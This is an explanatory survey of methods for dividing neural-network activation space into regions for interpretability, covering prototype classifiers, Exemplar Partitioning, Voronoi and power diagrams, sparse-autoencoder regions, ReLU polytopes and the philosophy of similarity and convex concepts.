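ProtoPNet's prototypes explain its own decisions, not those of a network that someone has already trained without them. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, show that many ordinary image classifiers already have the form of a prototype model. Their result covers convolutional networks that end in average pooling. Such a network produces a vector h_r at each of R positions in the image and averages these vectors. It then scores class j by taking the dot product of the average with a column of weights, c_j. The order of these two operations makes no difference:

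((1/R) Σ_r h_r) · c_j = (1/R) Σ_r (h_r · c_j)

Suppose two positions have vectors (4, 0) and (0, 2), and the class's column c_j is (1, 0.5). The average vector is (2, 1), and its dot product with c_j is 2.5. The two positions' own dot products with c_j are 4 and 1, which also average 2.5. The class score is therefore the average similarity between the positions and the prototype c_j, measured by dot product.

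The equation is exact, but the columns are poor prototypes. When Boubekki and Clemmensen trained ResNet34, a standard image network, on three collections of images, the average cosine between a class's column and that class's activations was only about 0.5. Training pushes each column to give its own class the highest score, which it can do without pointing at the middle of the class. Part of the gap may also come from the offset that all the activations share, since a column can separate classes without including it.

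To get prototypes that fit the data, they used KMEx, a method from *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023). KMEx runs k-means separately on the pooled activations of each class, then assigns a new image to the class of the nearest centroid. With one centroid per class, the cosine rose to between 0.79 and 0.93. ProtoPNet's prototypes scored at least 0.95, but they also scored at least 0.92 with images of other classes, so a high cosine alone doesn't show that a prototype is specific to its class.

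Boubekki and Clemmensen's own extension applies k-means to the vectors at individual positions, before they are averaged. Each position votes for the class of its nearest centroid, and the image is assigned the class with the most votes. The assignments also divide the image into segments, and the training patch nearest to each centroid shows what that centroid's segment contains. A second version adds the outputs of earlier layers, which give a finer map. The table shows the percentage of test images that each version classified correctly.

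| Classifier | Digits (MNIST) | Objects (STL10) | Birds (CUB-200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99.4 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| KMEx | 99.4 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| K-means on last block | 99.4 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| K-means on last three blocks | 98.5 | 77.9 | 52.8 |
| ProtoPNet | 99.4 | 72.7 | 66.4 |

Including earlier layers leads to a loss of 26 percentage points on birds compared with the original network, although Boubekki and Clemmensen describe the loss as slight. The loss is much smaller when only the last block is used.

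The exact equivalence holds only for the original columns, which fit the data badly. The k-means versions fit better, but they are new classifiers built on the same activations. Their similar accuracy doesn't show that they make the same decisions as the original network, because equally accurate classifiers can misclassify different images. The class labels also determine part of the clustering. K-means runs within each class, so a patch of blue sky behind a gull and one behind a tern must go to different clusters.

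### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning builds clusters around observed activations of a language model, without class labels. It is a form of leader clustering, which Hartigan described in 1975. Leader clustering needs an approximate cluster radius instead of a number of clusters, as Arnold notes in a software package description, *Leader Clustering Algorithm* (2023).

Rumbelow first centres the activations and rescales them to length one, then defines the distance between two of them as 1 minus their cosine. To set the threshold θ, Rumbelow samples pairs of activations and takes the p-th percentile of their distances. With p = 10, for example, a tenth of random pairs lie within θ of each other. Using a percentile adjusts θ to how spread out the activations are at each layer, whereas a fixed distance could be strict at one layer and loose at another.

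The activations then arrive in a stream, and the first becomes an exemplar. For each later activation x, the method finds the nearest exemplar e and applies one rule:

- If 1 − x · e ≤ θ, x joins the region of e.
- Otherwise, x becomes the exemplar of a new region.

This guarantees that no two exemplars lie within θ of each other. It also makes the exemplars depend on the order of the text, because each one is the first activation to arrive in its part of the space rather than the most central one, as a medoid would be.

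The method stops once a full batch of activations produces no new region. The standard batch has 128 sequences of 128 tokens, or 16,384 activations. Rumbelow points out that later text may still add regions after such a batch. If one activation in 16,384 would still start a new region, and activations are independent, a batch has about a 37% chance of producing none.

For each region, the dictionary (the finished list of regions) stores the exemplar, the average of the members, the number of members and a coherence score that measures how closely the members agree. It can also keep an index of the inputs that the members came from. The average moves as members join, but it doesn't affect which activations join, so the drift in the earlier example can't occur.

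However, the stored average doesn't quite match the final region, because the method makes only one pass through the data. In the stream 0, 1.8, 2.8, 3.5 with a threshold of 2, the activation 1.8 joins the region of 0 because 2.8 hasn't arrived yet. The finished dictionary would assign 1.8 to the exemplar 2.8, which is nearer, but 1.8 still counts towards the size and average of the first region.

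Rumbelow also compared the two kinds of prototype using a dictionary of 203 regions at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, rebuilding each activation as its component in the direction of the nearest prototype. As one would expect, averages did slightly better, explaining 53% of the variance compared with 50% for exemplars.

An exemplar gives researchers a common reference point for comparing models. It comes from a single input, unlike an average of thousands of activations, so a researcher can run that input through a second model and see which region its activation falls into.

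### Three ways to read a dictionary

The simplest way to describe a new activation is by hard assignment, which names the region of its nearest exemplar. With 203 regions, this reduces the activation's 2,304 numbers to at most log₂ 203, or about 7.7, bits. The reader also can't tell whether the activation was close to the exemplar or merely closer to it than to the others. An activation unlike any in the original text still gets a region, although its large distance from the nearest exemplar can flag it as unfamiliar. Rumbelow found that activations from random tokens lay farther from their nearest exemplars than those from ordinary text.

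A second option is to list the nearest n exemplars. This can recover information that is lost by keeping only the nearest one. In a small test, for example, the second-nearest exemplar matched the less prominent of two colour words. The value of n is not fixed and can be changed after the dictionary is finished.

The third option is to keep the distances to all the exemplars. With few exemplars, this is a compressed description of the activation. With 2,304 or more that span the whole space, the distances determine the activation's direction exactly and lose only its magnitude. But the list then contains at least as many numbers as the activation and is no easier to interpret. Much of the method's appeal as an explanation therefore comes from short lists, which lose the most information.

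### Size and cost

A lower percentile makes the threshold stricter and produces more regions. The table lists the sizes of the dictionaries Rumbelow built from the Pile, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests.

| Percentile | Regions, layer 12 | Activations used | Regions, layer 20 (tuned) | Activations used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
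| 10 | 203 | 0.34 million | – | – |
| 8 | 325 | 0.48 million | 226 | 0.29 million |
| 4 | 1,193 | 1.02 million | 686 | 0.57 million |
| 2 | 5,129 | 5.03 million | 2,037 | 1.59 million |
| 1 | 20,295 | 15.1 million | 5,796 | 3.62 million |
| 0.5 | – | – | 18,674 | 11.9 million |

Halving the percentile roughly quadruples the number of regions at layer 12 and triples it at layer 20. As with k-means, the growth does not level off at any size. The data determine how many regions a given threshold produces, but the researcher still has to choose the threshold.

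The regions are also much smaller than one might expect from the threshold. At the 10th percentile, an activation has on average 10% of the others within θ, but the average region holds only 0.5% of them. This is partly because the areas within θ of neighbouring exemplars overlap, and each activation is assigned to only one exemplar. Any activation far from the rest also gets its own exemplar, whereas k-means would tend to place more of its centroids in the crowded parts of the space.

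Rumbelow compares the number of activations used to build the dictionaries with the number used to train Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma models. A standard Gemma Scope SAE has about 16,000 features and was trained on 4 billion activations. The layer 20 dictionary at the 1st percentile used 3.62 million, about 1,100 times fewer, but it has only about a third as many regions as the SAE has features. The two dictionaries closest to the SAE in size, with 20,295 and 18,674 regions, used about 265 and 335 times fewer activations.

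Rumbelow cautions that these counts don't measure computation, because the method has to compare each activation with every exemplar so far. But even comparing all 15.1 million activations at layer 12 with the full 20,295 exemplars would take only about 300 billion dot products. The SAE's encoder alone needs about 65 trillion to process its training data once, and training adds further calculations to adjust the weights. The method therefore does save computation, which matters more because its dictionaries also did well against SAEs on a test of concept detection.

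### Chat, mathematics and code

The number of regions isn't fixed in advance, so Rumbelow used it to compare different kinds of text, including chat, mathematics and code. The chat came from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with AI assistants, the mathematics from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the code from two sets of short programming exercises. Rumbelow built a separate dictionary for each at three layers of Gemma-2-2B. The threshold at each layer was the 8th percentile of distances in the Pile.

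| Text | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 58 | 73 | 89 |
| Mathematics | 50 | 62 | 54 |
| Code | 44 | 42 | 42 |

Chat had the most regions at every layer and code had the fewest. The ratio of chat regions to code regions rose from 1.3 at layer 4 to 2.1 at layer 20. This suggests that conversations occupy a larger part of activation space than programming exercises, particularly in later layers.

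These figures are the number of exemplars needed to cover the activations at one threshold, not the number of concepts the network uses for each kind of text. A different threshold would give different figures. Since Rumbelow set the threshold separately at each layer, the growth for chat means that chat spreads out relative to the general text of the Pile, but not necessarily in absolute terms. Some of the difference may also be because short programming exercises are less varied than code in general.

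The stopping rule also makes the exact sizes doubtful. The build for code at layer 4 ended after only 13,755 activations, fewer than one standard batch, because shorter texts make smaller batches. An earlier run at layer 12 used the looser 10th percentile, which should give noticeably fewer regions. But it produced 72 regions for chat and 57 for mathematics, and both builds were still adding regions when they reached the limit of 200,000 activations each. The later builds, with the stricter threshold, stopped at 73 and 62 regions after fewer than 80,000 activations each, and would probably have produced more if they had continued.

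Chat, mathematics and code ranked in the same order in both runs, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the sizes. Rumbelow proposes repeating the experiment with a separate threshold for each kind of text and a longer wait before stopping, to find out how much of the difference comes from the text itself.

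## Dividing the whole space: Voronoi cells, power diagrams and polytopes

Whether prototypes are averages or exemplars, assigning every point to the nearest one divides all of activation space into Voronoi cells, including regions with no data. For example, prototypes at 0, 4 and 10 on a line put boundaries at 2 and 7. An activation at 1,000 is assigned to the prototype at 10, even if the sample contained no activations near 1,000.

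In high dimensions, most of a cell lies far from any data, so a label based on the cell's known members describes only a tiny part of it. A bounded region with flat sides needs at least three sides in the plane, four in ordinary space and n + 1 in n dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a bounded cell would need at least 2,305 sides and as many neighbouring prototypes. With only 203 exemplars or 1,000 centroids, every cell extends to infinity.

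### Flat boundaries and convex cells

The boundary between the cells of two prototypes p and q consists of the points x at equal distance from both:

‖x − p‖² = ‖x − q‖²

Both sides contain ‖x‖², which cancels when they are multiplied out, leaving

2(q − p) · x = ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

This is the equation of a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a straight line. It passes through the midpoint between p and q, at right angles to the line joining them. If p = (0, 0) and q = (4, 2), the boundary is 2x₁ + x₂ = 5, which contains the midpoint (2, 1).

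The cells are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a cell stays inside it. The cell of p is the overlap of the sides of the hyperplanes that contain p, one for each other prototype. Each side is convex, so the line between two points in the cell stays inside every side, and therefore inside the cell.

Any blend of two activations from the same cell therefore also belongs to that cell, which gives researchers a way to test a clustering. Janiak and colleagues found that a model's output can change abruptly as one activation is gradually blended into another. If this happens between two activations in the same cell, the clustering has grouped together activations that the network distinguishes.

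The cells in Exemplar Partitioning are also convex. After centring, an activation x is closer in angle to exemplar e than to exemplar f if x · e is greater than x · f, so the boundary is the hyperplane x · (e − f) = 0. Every such hyperplane passes through the mean, so the cells are cones that meet there. A tiny shift can therefore move an activation near the mean from one cone to another.

Other distance measures can produce cells that aren't convex. Manhattan distance, for example, adds up the differences along each coordinate. Suppose the prototypes are (0, 0) and (8, 4). The point (5, 0) is 5 from the first and 7 from the second, and (1, 8) is 9 from the first and 11 from the second, so both are in the first prototype's cell. But their midpoint, (3, 4), is 7 from the first and 5 from the second, so it is in the second prototype's cell.

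### Prototypes with weights

In a power diagram, each prototype μ_i also has a weight α_i, and a point x belongs to the prototype with the smallest value of

‖x − μ_i‖² − α_i

Equal weights give an ordinary Voronoi diagram. Unequal weights move the boundaries but keep them flat, because ‖x‖² still cancels. On a line, the boundary between μ₁ and μ₂ is at

(μ₁ + μ₂)/2 + (α₁ − α₂)/(2(μ₂ − μ₁))

If two prototypes are at 0 and 10 and have equal weights, the boundary between them is at 5. Giving the first a weight of 40 and the second a weight of 0 moves the boundary to 7. Raising the first weight to 120 moves it to 11, which puts the prototype at 10 in the other prototype's cell. A cell can also disappear. If prototypes at 0, 4 and 8 have weights 0, −20 and 0, no point belongs to the middle one.

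If a mixture model's clouds are round and equally wide but differ in how common they are, assigning each activation to its most probable cloud divides the space into a power diagram. The weight of cloud k is 2σ² ln π_k, where σ² is the variance and π_k is the cloud's share of the activations. For clouds centered at 0 and 4 with variance 1 and shares of 90% and 10%, the boundary moves from the midpoint, 2, to about 2.55.

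The mixtures of factor analyzers that Shafran and colleagues trained can have more irregular regions, because each cloud has its own shape. In the earlier example, the two regions have means at (2, 1) and (8, 1) and horizontal variances of 10 and 1. An activation at (12, 1) is nearer to the second mean, but it belongs to the first region because its squared distance divided by the variance is 100/10 = 10 for the first region and 16/1 = 16 for the second. The first region therefore has two pieces, with the second region between them.

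### Concepts as convex regions

The idea that a concept is a region of a space is older than its use on language models. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed conceptual spaces as the higher-level theory of representation that neural networks largely lacked. The dimensions of a conceptual space are qualities, such as hue, saturation and brightness for colour, and distance measures dissimilarity. Researchers usually construct these spaces from people's judgements of similarity, and a few dimensions are often enough. Douven notes in *The Rationality of Vagueness* that three-dimensional spaces predict well how similar people will find two faces.

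Gärdenfors's book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) proposed that natural concepts, the kind people find useful in thinking and talking, are convex regions. If two shades are both red, every shade between them should be red too. One argument for this is that convex concepts can take little memory. A person can remember one prototype for each colour and classify any shade by its nearest prototype, which gives convex categories when distance is Euclidean. There is also evidence that people's categories for colours, tastes and vowels are convex.

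In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández-Conde replies that the arguments for convexity support only a weaker condition, that regions be star-shaped. If objects become more typical as they get closer to a prototype, the line from any member to the prototype should stay inside the region, but the line between two ordinary members may leave it.

For example, age and height rise together in childhood, so children occupy a slanted band in a space with those two dimensions. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) points out that, under Manhattan distance's definition of "between", only axis-aligned boxes are convex. A box that contained all the children would also contain two-year-olds as tall as teenagers. *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) therefore represents "child" and "adult" as star-shaped regions.

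Hernández-Conde also doubts that psychological distance is exactly Euclidean. Minkowski distance raises each coordinate difference to a power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, so p = 1 gives Manhattan distance and p = 2 gives Euclidean distance. In one experiment on similarity judgements, p = 1.7 fitted best, and Hernández-Conde shows that cells drawn with that value can be non-convex.

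Even with Euclidean distance, people might give more weight to concepts they know well. Hernández-Conde suggests multiplying the distance to a prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples a person has seen. Suppose someone has seen one fox and hundreds of dogs, and the fox and dog prototypes are at (0, 0) and (6, 0). Distances to the fox prototype are doubled, so the fox region is a disc of radius 4 around (−2, 0). The dog region surrounds this disc, so it has a hole and isn't convex. Weights that multiply distances can therefore curve boundaries, unlike the weights in a power diagram, which only shift them.

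In *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors replies that showing how convexity could fail doesn't show that it does. He argues that convexity is an empirical prediction, which has content because it could fail. He also denies that all concepts come from Voronoi cells. For example, length has no prototypes, yet "long" and "short" still cover convex regions.

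This defence doesn't apply to clusters of activations. Human categories could turn out not to be convex, but k-means cells are convex whatever the data, and so are the cells of randomly placed prototypes. A convex cell is therefore no evidence that its cluster is a concept.

Douven points out that random planes through colour space also cut it into convex pieces, and that some of those pieces would mix shades that any normal observer would call different colours. Choosing the prototypes first doesn't solve the problem, because a prototype is the best example of a concept, so the concept has to exist already.

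Douven and Gärdenfors therefore add requirements: a good set of concepts should, among other things, take little memory, cover the space fairly evenly and allow prototypes that are typical of their own concept and easy to tell apart. But on a round disc, any rotation of a good division is equally good. Douven replies that real colour space is lopsided enough to single out one division, or nearly so. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, question whether convexity and economy make concepts natural or only easy to store.

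### Prototypical areas and thick boundaries

In a Voronoi diagram, the only borderline cases are points exactly equidistant from two prototypes, so the boundary has no width. Douven, Decock and colleagues (2011), in *Vagueness*, object that some shades on the border between red and orange are clearly more red than orange. They call this the thickness problem.

Their solution starts by treating a prototype as an area rather than a point, because people accept many slightly different shades as typical red. Gärdenfors had already suggested using circles with centre p and radius c, and replacing the distance d from the centre with √(d² − c²). This gives a power diagram with weights c², so the boundaries still have no width.

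Douven and colleagues instead choose one point from each prototypical area, draw the Voronoi diagram and repeat this for every possible choice. A point is a clear case of red if it falls in the red cell in every diagram. If it falls in the red cell in some diagrams but not in others, or on a boundary, it is a borderline case. The clear cases of each concept still form a convex region. They also prove that if each prototypical area is in one piece and the areas don't overlap, every borderline case lies on a boundary in at least one of the diagrams.

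Their example uses the wavelength of light, in nanometres. Suppose a person finds 500–520 typically green, 570–580 typically yellow and 650–660 typically red. The lowest possible boundary between green and yellow is (500 + 570)/2 = 535, and the highest is (520 + 580)/2 = 550, so wavelengths between 535 and 550 are borderline. The borderline range between yellow and red runs from 610 to 620. In one dimension, the width of a borderline range is always the average width of the two prototypical areas.

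Douven and colleagues determine which colour a borderline case is closer to by measuring its distance to the farthest point of each colour's prototypical area. A wavelength of 537 nm is at most 37 nm from typical green and 43 nm from typical yellow, so this borderline case is closer to green. Douven reports that later experiments have supported the account.

The borderline range still has sharp edges, at 535 and 550 in this example. Douven prefers a later version in which membership is a matter of degree and stays close to 1 just past the edge.

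A similar construction could work for activations. Several runs of k-means produce slightly different centroids, so a researcher could match the clusters across runs and overlay their cells. The activations whose cluster changes between runs would form the thick boundary.

### The regions of a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders also divide activation space into regions, though researchers rarely describe them that way. In a TopK SAE, the encoder computes a score for each feature,

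v_i = w_i · x + b_i

where w_i is the feature's encoder vector and b_i its bias. It then keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, prove that the resulting regions form a power diagram of order K, in which each region contains the points that share the same K nearest centroids, with nearness measured as in any power diagram.

The proof depends on choosing the right centroids and weights:

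μ_i = w_i and α_i = 2b_i + ‖w_i‖²

Substituting these into the power diagram's formula gives

‖x − μ_i‖² − α_i = ‖x‖² − 2(w_i · x + b_i)

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every feature, so the features with the K highest scores are also the K nearest. Conversely, given any centroids μ_i and weights α_i, setting w_i = μ_i and b_i = (α_i − ‖μ_i‖²)/2 produces an encoder with those regions.

Three features on a line, with encoder weights 0, 2 and 4 and biases 0, −2 and −8, all have α_i = 0, so for K = 1 their regions are ordinary Voronoi cells with boundaries at 1 and 3. Raising the second bias to −1 raises that feature's α to 2 and widens its cell to run from 0.5 to 3.5. With the original biases and K = 2, the first two features are active below 2 and the last two above it. The first and third are never active together, so that pair has no region.

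For K greater than 1, the regions also form an ordinary power diagram, with one centroid for each set of K features at the average of their encoder vectors. But not every power diagram can arise this way. For example, six centroids that are the midpoints between four points can't be adjusted, along with their weights, as freely as six independent ones. Budd and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, but their example is wrong. They say that the six corners of a regular hexagon cannot be the midpoints between four points, but they can if the four points are the corners and centre of an equilateral triangle.

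Researchers normally interpret an SAE's individual features, not its regions. With 4,096 features, there are about 8.4 million possible pairs and 11 billion triples. Researchers use much larger values of K, at which most regions would contain no activation from any sample. The centroids are encoder vectors and may lie far from the activations in their regions, whereas k-means centroids are averages of activations.

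### What SAEs add to k-means, and what they give up

K-means can be written as an autoencoder. The encoder turns an activation into a list with a 1 for its cluster and a 0 for every other cluster, and the decoder outputs that cluster's centroid. The squared reconstruction error is then the k-means objective.

Budd and colleagues describe SAEs as a generalisation of this autoencoder in which the code can vary within a region and there can be more regions than features. Even with K = 1, an SAE is more flexible than k-means, because it can place reconstructions anywhere along a line instead of at a single point.

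Budd and colleagues then ask what would reconstruct activations best if each region could have its own description. The answer combines k-means with local principal components, the directions in which a region's activations spread most. The reconstruction of x in region i is

x̄_i + Σ_l (ξ_l · (x − x̄_i)) ξ_l

where x̄_i is the region's average and the ξ_l are its principal components, each of length one. If every nonzero coefficient adds a penalty λ to the loss, a component is worth keeping when the variance along it exceeds λ. A region whose activations spread in many directions therefore gets a longer code than one whose activations lie close to a line.

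This reconstructs at least as well as an SAE with the same regions and the same number of active features in each, because the SAE is a special case in which all regions share one list of directions. In a small test with 100 points from three clusters in the plane, the SAE had lower error than k-means but higher error than k-means with one principal component per cluster.

But local components don't share a meaning across regions. Suppose one cluster is centred at (0, 0) and spreads horizontally, while another is centred at (10, 0) and spreads vertically. A coefficient of 3 gives the point (3, 0) in the first and (10, 3) in the second, so a researcher would have to interpret each region's components separately. An SAE uses the same direction for a feature wherever that feature is active, so one label can apply across many regions.

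The theorem compares methods with the same regions, so it is compatible with the results of Shafran and colleagues, whose mixtures also use local directions but sometimes had a higher error than SAEs. Those mixtures had at most 32,000 regions, while an SAE can combine its shared directions into far more regions without storing a separate description for each.

### The network's own polytopes

The divisions described so far come from a researcher's procedure, but some networks also divide activation space themselves. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max(0, w · x + b), so it is active on one side of a hyperplane and outputs zero on the other. A layer of these units cuts the space into flat-sided convex regions called polytopes. Within each polytope, the layer computes a single affine function, meaning that it multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed offset.

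For example, the function max(0, x) − 2max(0, x − 1) uses two ReLUs, which switch on at 0 and at 1. Its output is 0 below 0, x between 0 and 1, and 2 − x above 1. The two switching points divide the line into three polytopes, which are defined without any prototype or distance measure. Later layers add more boundaries, which bend where they cross earlier ones.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed polytopes as a basis for interpreting networks. Each polytope has a spline code, a list of ones and zeros recording which units in the later layers are on. Neighbouring polytopes differ in whether a single unit is on, so the network usually treats them similarly. There are far too many polytopes to study one by one, so the paper suggested that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes.

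Black and colleagues tested three predictions on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and on small GPT-2 language models. The first was that small regions of activation space have a single meaning even where directions don't. They used HDBSCAN to cluster activations and, separately, spline codes. Most of the activation clusters had a single meaning, such as DNA sequences or a particular emotional state. The spline-code clusters were also meaningful; one grouped "http" with "https". This is weak evidence for the importance of polytopes, since any method that groups similar activations should find such clusters. Directions from a standard factoring method also mostly had a single meaning.

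The second prediction was that more polytope boundaries separate images of different classes than images of the same class. Black and colleagues counted the units that differed between two images' spline codes and divided by the Euclidean distance between the activations. This boundary density was higher between classes than within them, and the gap grew in later layers. The gap was small but statistically very clear, and it was absent in an untrained network. Training therefore seems to put more boundaries between classes, but a researcher can't use a small average difference to find where one concept ends and another begins.

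The third prediction was that scaling an activation up or down changes its meaning where boundaries are dense. Black and colleagues found a dense shell of boundaries between the activation and the origin. But when they scaled activations up, the predicted class often changed in places with few boundaries. They concluded that polytopes mark at most the lower limit of the magnitudes at which a direction keeps its meaning.

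Black and colleagues were unsure whether polytopes were worth the added complexity. If networks represent most things as directions, polytopes may add little. Many language models also use smooth activation functions, which don't create sharp boundaries, and attention multiplies activations together in ways that polytopes don't capture.

Another objection is that transformers rescale activations before each layer. The scale depends on everything the activation represents, so unrelated features could move a feature into a different polytope. If all the boundaries passed through the origin, rescaling would not move an activation between polytopes, but polytopes would then behave much like directions. The existence of polytopes is also not enough by itself to show that they correspond to concepts, because a random ReLU network has them too.

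Later work has used the same geometry for other purposes. Budd and colleagues applied it to SAEs, citing a 2024 study by Humayun and colleagues that linked the density of a network's regions to how well it generalises and resists small changes to its input. Janiak and colleagues, also in 2024, measured changes in the output instead of counting boundaries, which dealt more directly with meaning. A unit can switch on or off with almost no effect on the output, so a count of boundaries can include many that make no practical difference. Janiak and colleagues described their stable regions as much larger than polytopes, which suggests that a single polytope is too small to be a concept.

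## Why closeness does not divide activations into groups

Every division described so far has needed something besides closeness, such as centroids, exemplars or the switching points of a network's own units. This need follows from a short argument about relations, which holds for any distance measure and threshold unless the data happen to contain the right kind of gaps.

### The argument

*Ordered Sets for Data Analysis Part 1* (Kuznetsov, 2019) defines an equivalence relation as a relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. A relation is reflexive if it holds between everything and itself. It is symmetric if, whenever it holds between A and B, it also holds between B and A. It is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C.

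The argument's first premise is that every partition corresponds to exactly one equivalence relation. In any partition, "is in the same group as" is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Conversely, any equivalence relation produces a partition if each thing is grouped with everything equivalent to it. These groups cannot partly overlap. If X is in both A's group and B's group, then A and B are both equivalent to X, so they are equivalent to each other and their groups are the same.

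Closeness within a threshold is a tolerance relation, meaning that it is reflexive and symmetric but not necessarily transitive. On a number line with a threshold of 1, 0 is close to 1 and 1 is close to 2, but 0 is not close to 2. Kuznetsov's example compares two texts by dividing the number of key terms they share by the number that appear in either. If three texts have the key terms {river, bank}, {bank, loan} and {loan, rate}, the first and second score 1/3, as do the second and third, but the first and third score 0.

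So no partition can put activations in the same group exactly when they are close. Weakening this requirement doesn't help much. If close activations must always share a group, then 0, 1 and 2 all go together, although 0 and 2 are not close. If only close activations may share a group, three partitions qualify: {0, 1} and {2}, {0} and {1, 2}, or each activation on its own. Closeness doesn't favour any of them, so a procedure that outputs one must use an additional rule.

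### How far two short steps can go

Suppose two activations count as close if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8, which means an angle of at most 36.9 degrees. Take A = (0.8, 0.6), B = (1, 0) and C = (0.8, −0.6). A and B are close, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, and so are B and C. But the two angles add up to 73.7 degrees, so A and C have a cosine similarity of only 0.28 and are not close.

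This is the lowest value possible. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derives the general limit:

cos(A, C) ≥ cos(A, B) cos(B, C) − √((1 − cos²(A, B)) (1 − cos²(B, C)))

With both cosines at 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

Transitivity can fail almost every time in activation space, even though A and C will rarely be on exactly opposite sides of B. If all three are unit vectors and both A and C have a cosine of 0.8 with B, then A = 0.8B + 0.6u and C = 0.8B + 0.6v, where u and v are unit vectors perpendicular to B. The cosine between A and C is 0.64 + 0.36(u · v). Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so u · v is close to 0 and the cosine is about 0.64. If activations were spread evenly around B, each just meeting the similarity threshold with B, nearly every pair of them would fall below that threshold.

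For distances that obey the triangle inequality, the direct route is never longer than a detour:

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

Euclidean distance and the angle between two vectors both obey the triangle inequality, so two activations that are each within θ of a third can be at most 2θ apart. A chain of n such steps can cover a distance of nθ. With a cosine threshold of 0.8, five steps are enough to reach the opposite direction. A much stricter threshold of 0.99 allows about 8 degrees per step, so reaching the opposite direction takes 23 steps.

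The common distance 1 − cosine doesn't obey the triangle inequality. In the example, A and C are each 0.2 from B but 0.72 from each other, more than the 0.4 the inequality allows. This happens because, as Schubert explains, 1 − cosine equals half the squared Euclidean distance between vectors of length one, and squared distances break the inequality even on a line. The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

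Exemplar Partitioning measures distance as 1 − cosine, which does not satisfy the triangle inequality. At a threshold of θ, two members of the same region can be up to 4θ − 2θ² apart, nearly four times the threshold if θ is small. Measuring angles instead would restore the inequality without changing which activations count as close, but it would not make closeness transitive.

### Nearest neighbours and hubs

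Researchers can avoid choosing a distance by linking each activation to its k nearest neighbours, but this relation isn't symmetric. With k = 1 and activations at 0, 3 and 4, the nearest neighbour of 0 is 3, but the nearest neighbour of 3 is 4. Linking two activations whenever either is a nearest neighbour of the other makes the relation symmetric. It still isn't transitive, because 0 and 4 are both linked to 3 but not to each other.

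The asymmetry can become extreme in high dimensions. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each point appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others. The average is always five, but a few points, called hubs, can appear far more often, while many others hardly appear. For 10,000 random points drawn from a bell curve, the skewness of the counts was 0.118 in 3 dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100. Skewness also tended to rise with the number of dimensions across 50 real data sets (correlation 0.62).

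Hubs arise because some points are slightly closer than others to the mean of the data. If the mean is at the origin, the squared distance between points x and y is

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x · y

The squared distance between x and y is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x · y, and in high dimensions the last term is usually small compared with the others. A point x with an unusually small ‖x‖ is therefore a little closer than other points to almost every y. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) point out in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* that such a point, called a hub, can be the nearest neighbour of many points while being far from all of them.

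*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it describes hubs as a general consequence of high-dimensional geometry, whatever the distribution of the data. Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs when they used cosine on their bell-curve data, which fits the explanation above, because cosine ignores length. They don't expect most real data to be free of hubs, and later results support them. *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, found hubs in the activations of all the common image encoders it tested. In the least affected encoder, the top 1% of images appeared among the five nearest neighbours of other images more than four times as often as average, and 10% never appeared. Without hubs, the figures would be slightly above two times and below 1%.

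Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models, using 50,000 short fragments from each of three collections of text. When they compared the fragments by the Euclidean distance between their final activations, they found misleading hubs, which were neighbours of fragments with quite different meanings. A model predicts the next token by comparing its final activation with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, not by using the distance between fragments. This comparison also produced hubs, but they were common tokens such as "the" and the comma, which are often sensible guesses. On text from the Pile, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it wasn't.

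Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs don't occur when a fixed threshold determines which points are neighbours. But most clustering methods assign each activation to the nearest prototype, so a prototype near the mean can end up with too many of them. Rumbelow saw something similar with running averages as prototypes, which often drifted towards the overall mean and produced regions containing most of the activations. This is one reason Exemplar Partitioning uses fixed exemplars.

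### Similarity without a partition

The sorites, an ancient Greek puzzle, shows how a chain of similar things can link things that are different. It begins with a heap of sand and removes one grain at a time. Removing a single grain never seems to turn the heap into something else, yet the last grain is not a heap. In a modern version, a long row of colour patches runs from red to yellow, and nobody can tell neighbouring patches apart. The red patch still looks different from the yellow one, so "looks the same as" is not transitive. *Mathematical Aspects of Similarity and Quasianalysis* gives a formal example with the same structure, in which two whole numbers are similar if they differ by at most 1.

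In *Quasi-analysis*, a translated manuscript from 1923, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (2022) accepted that similarity isn't transitive and let groups overlap. His method uses only a list of similar pairs to form similarity circles. The members of a circle are all similar to one another, and nothing outside it is similar to all of them. If numbers count as similar when they differ by at most 1, then 0, 1, 2 and 3 form the circles {0, 1}, {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so 1 and 2 each belong to two circles.

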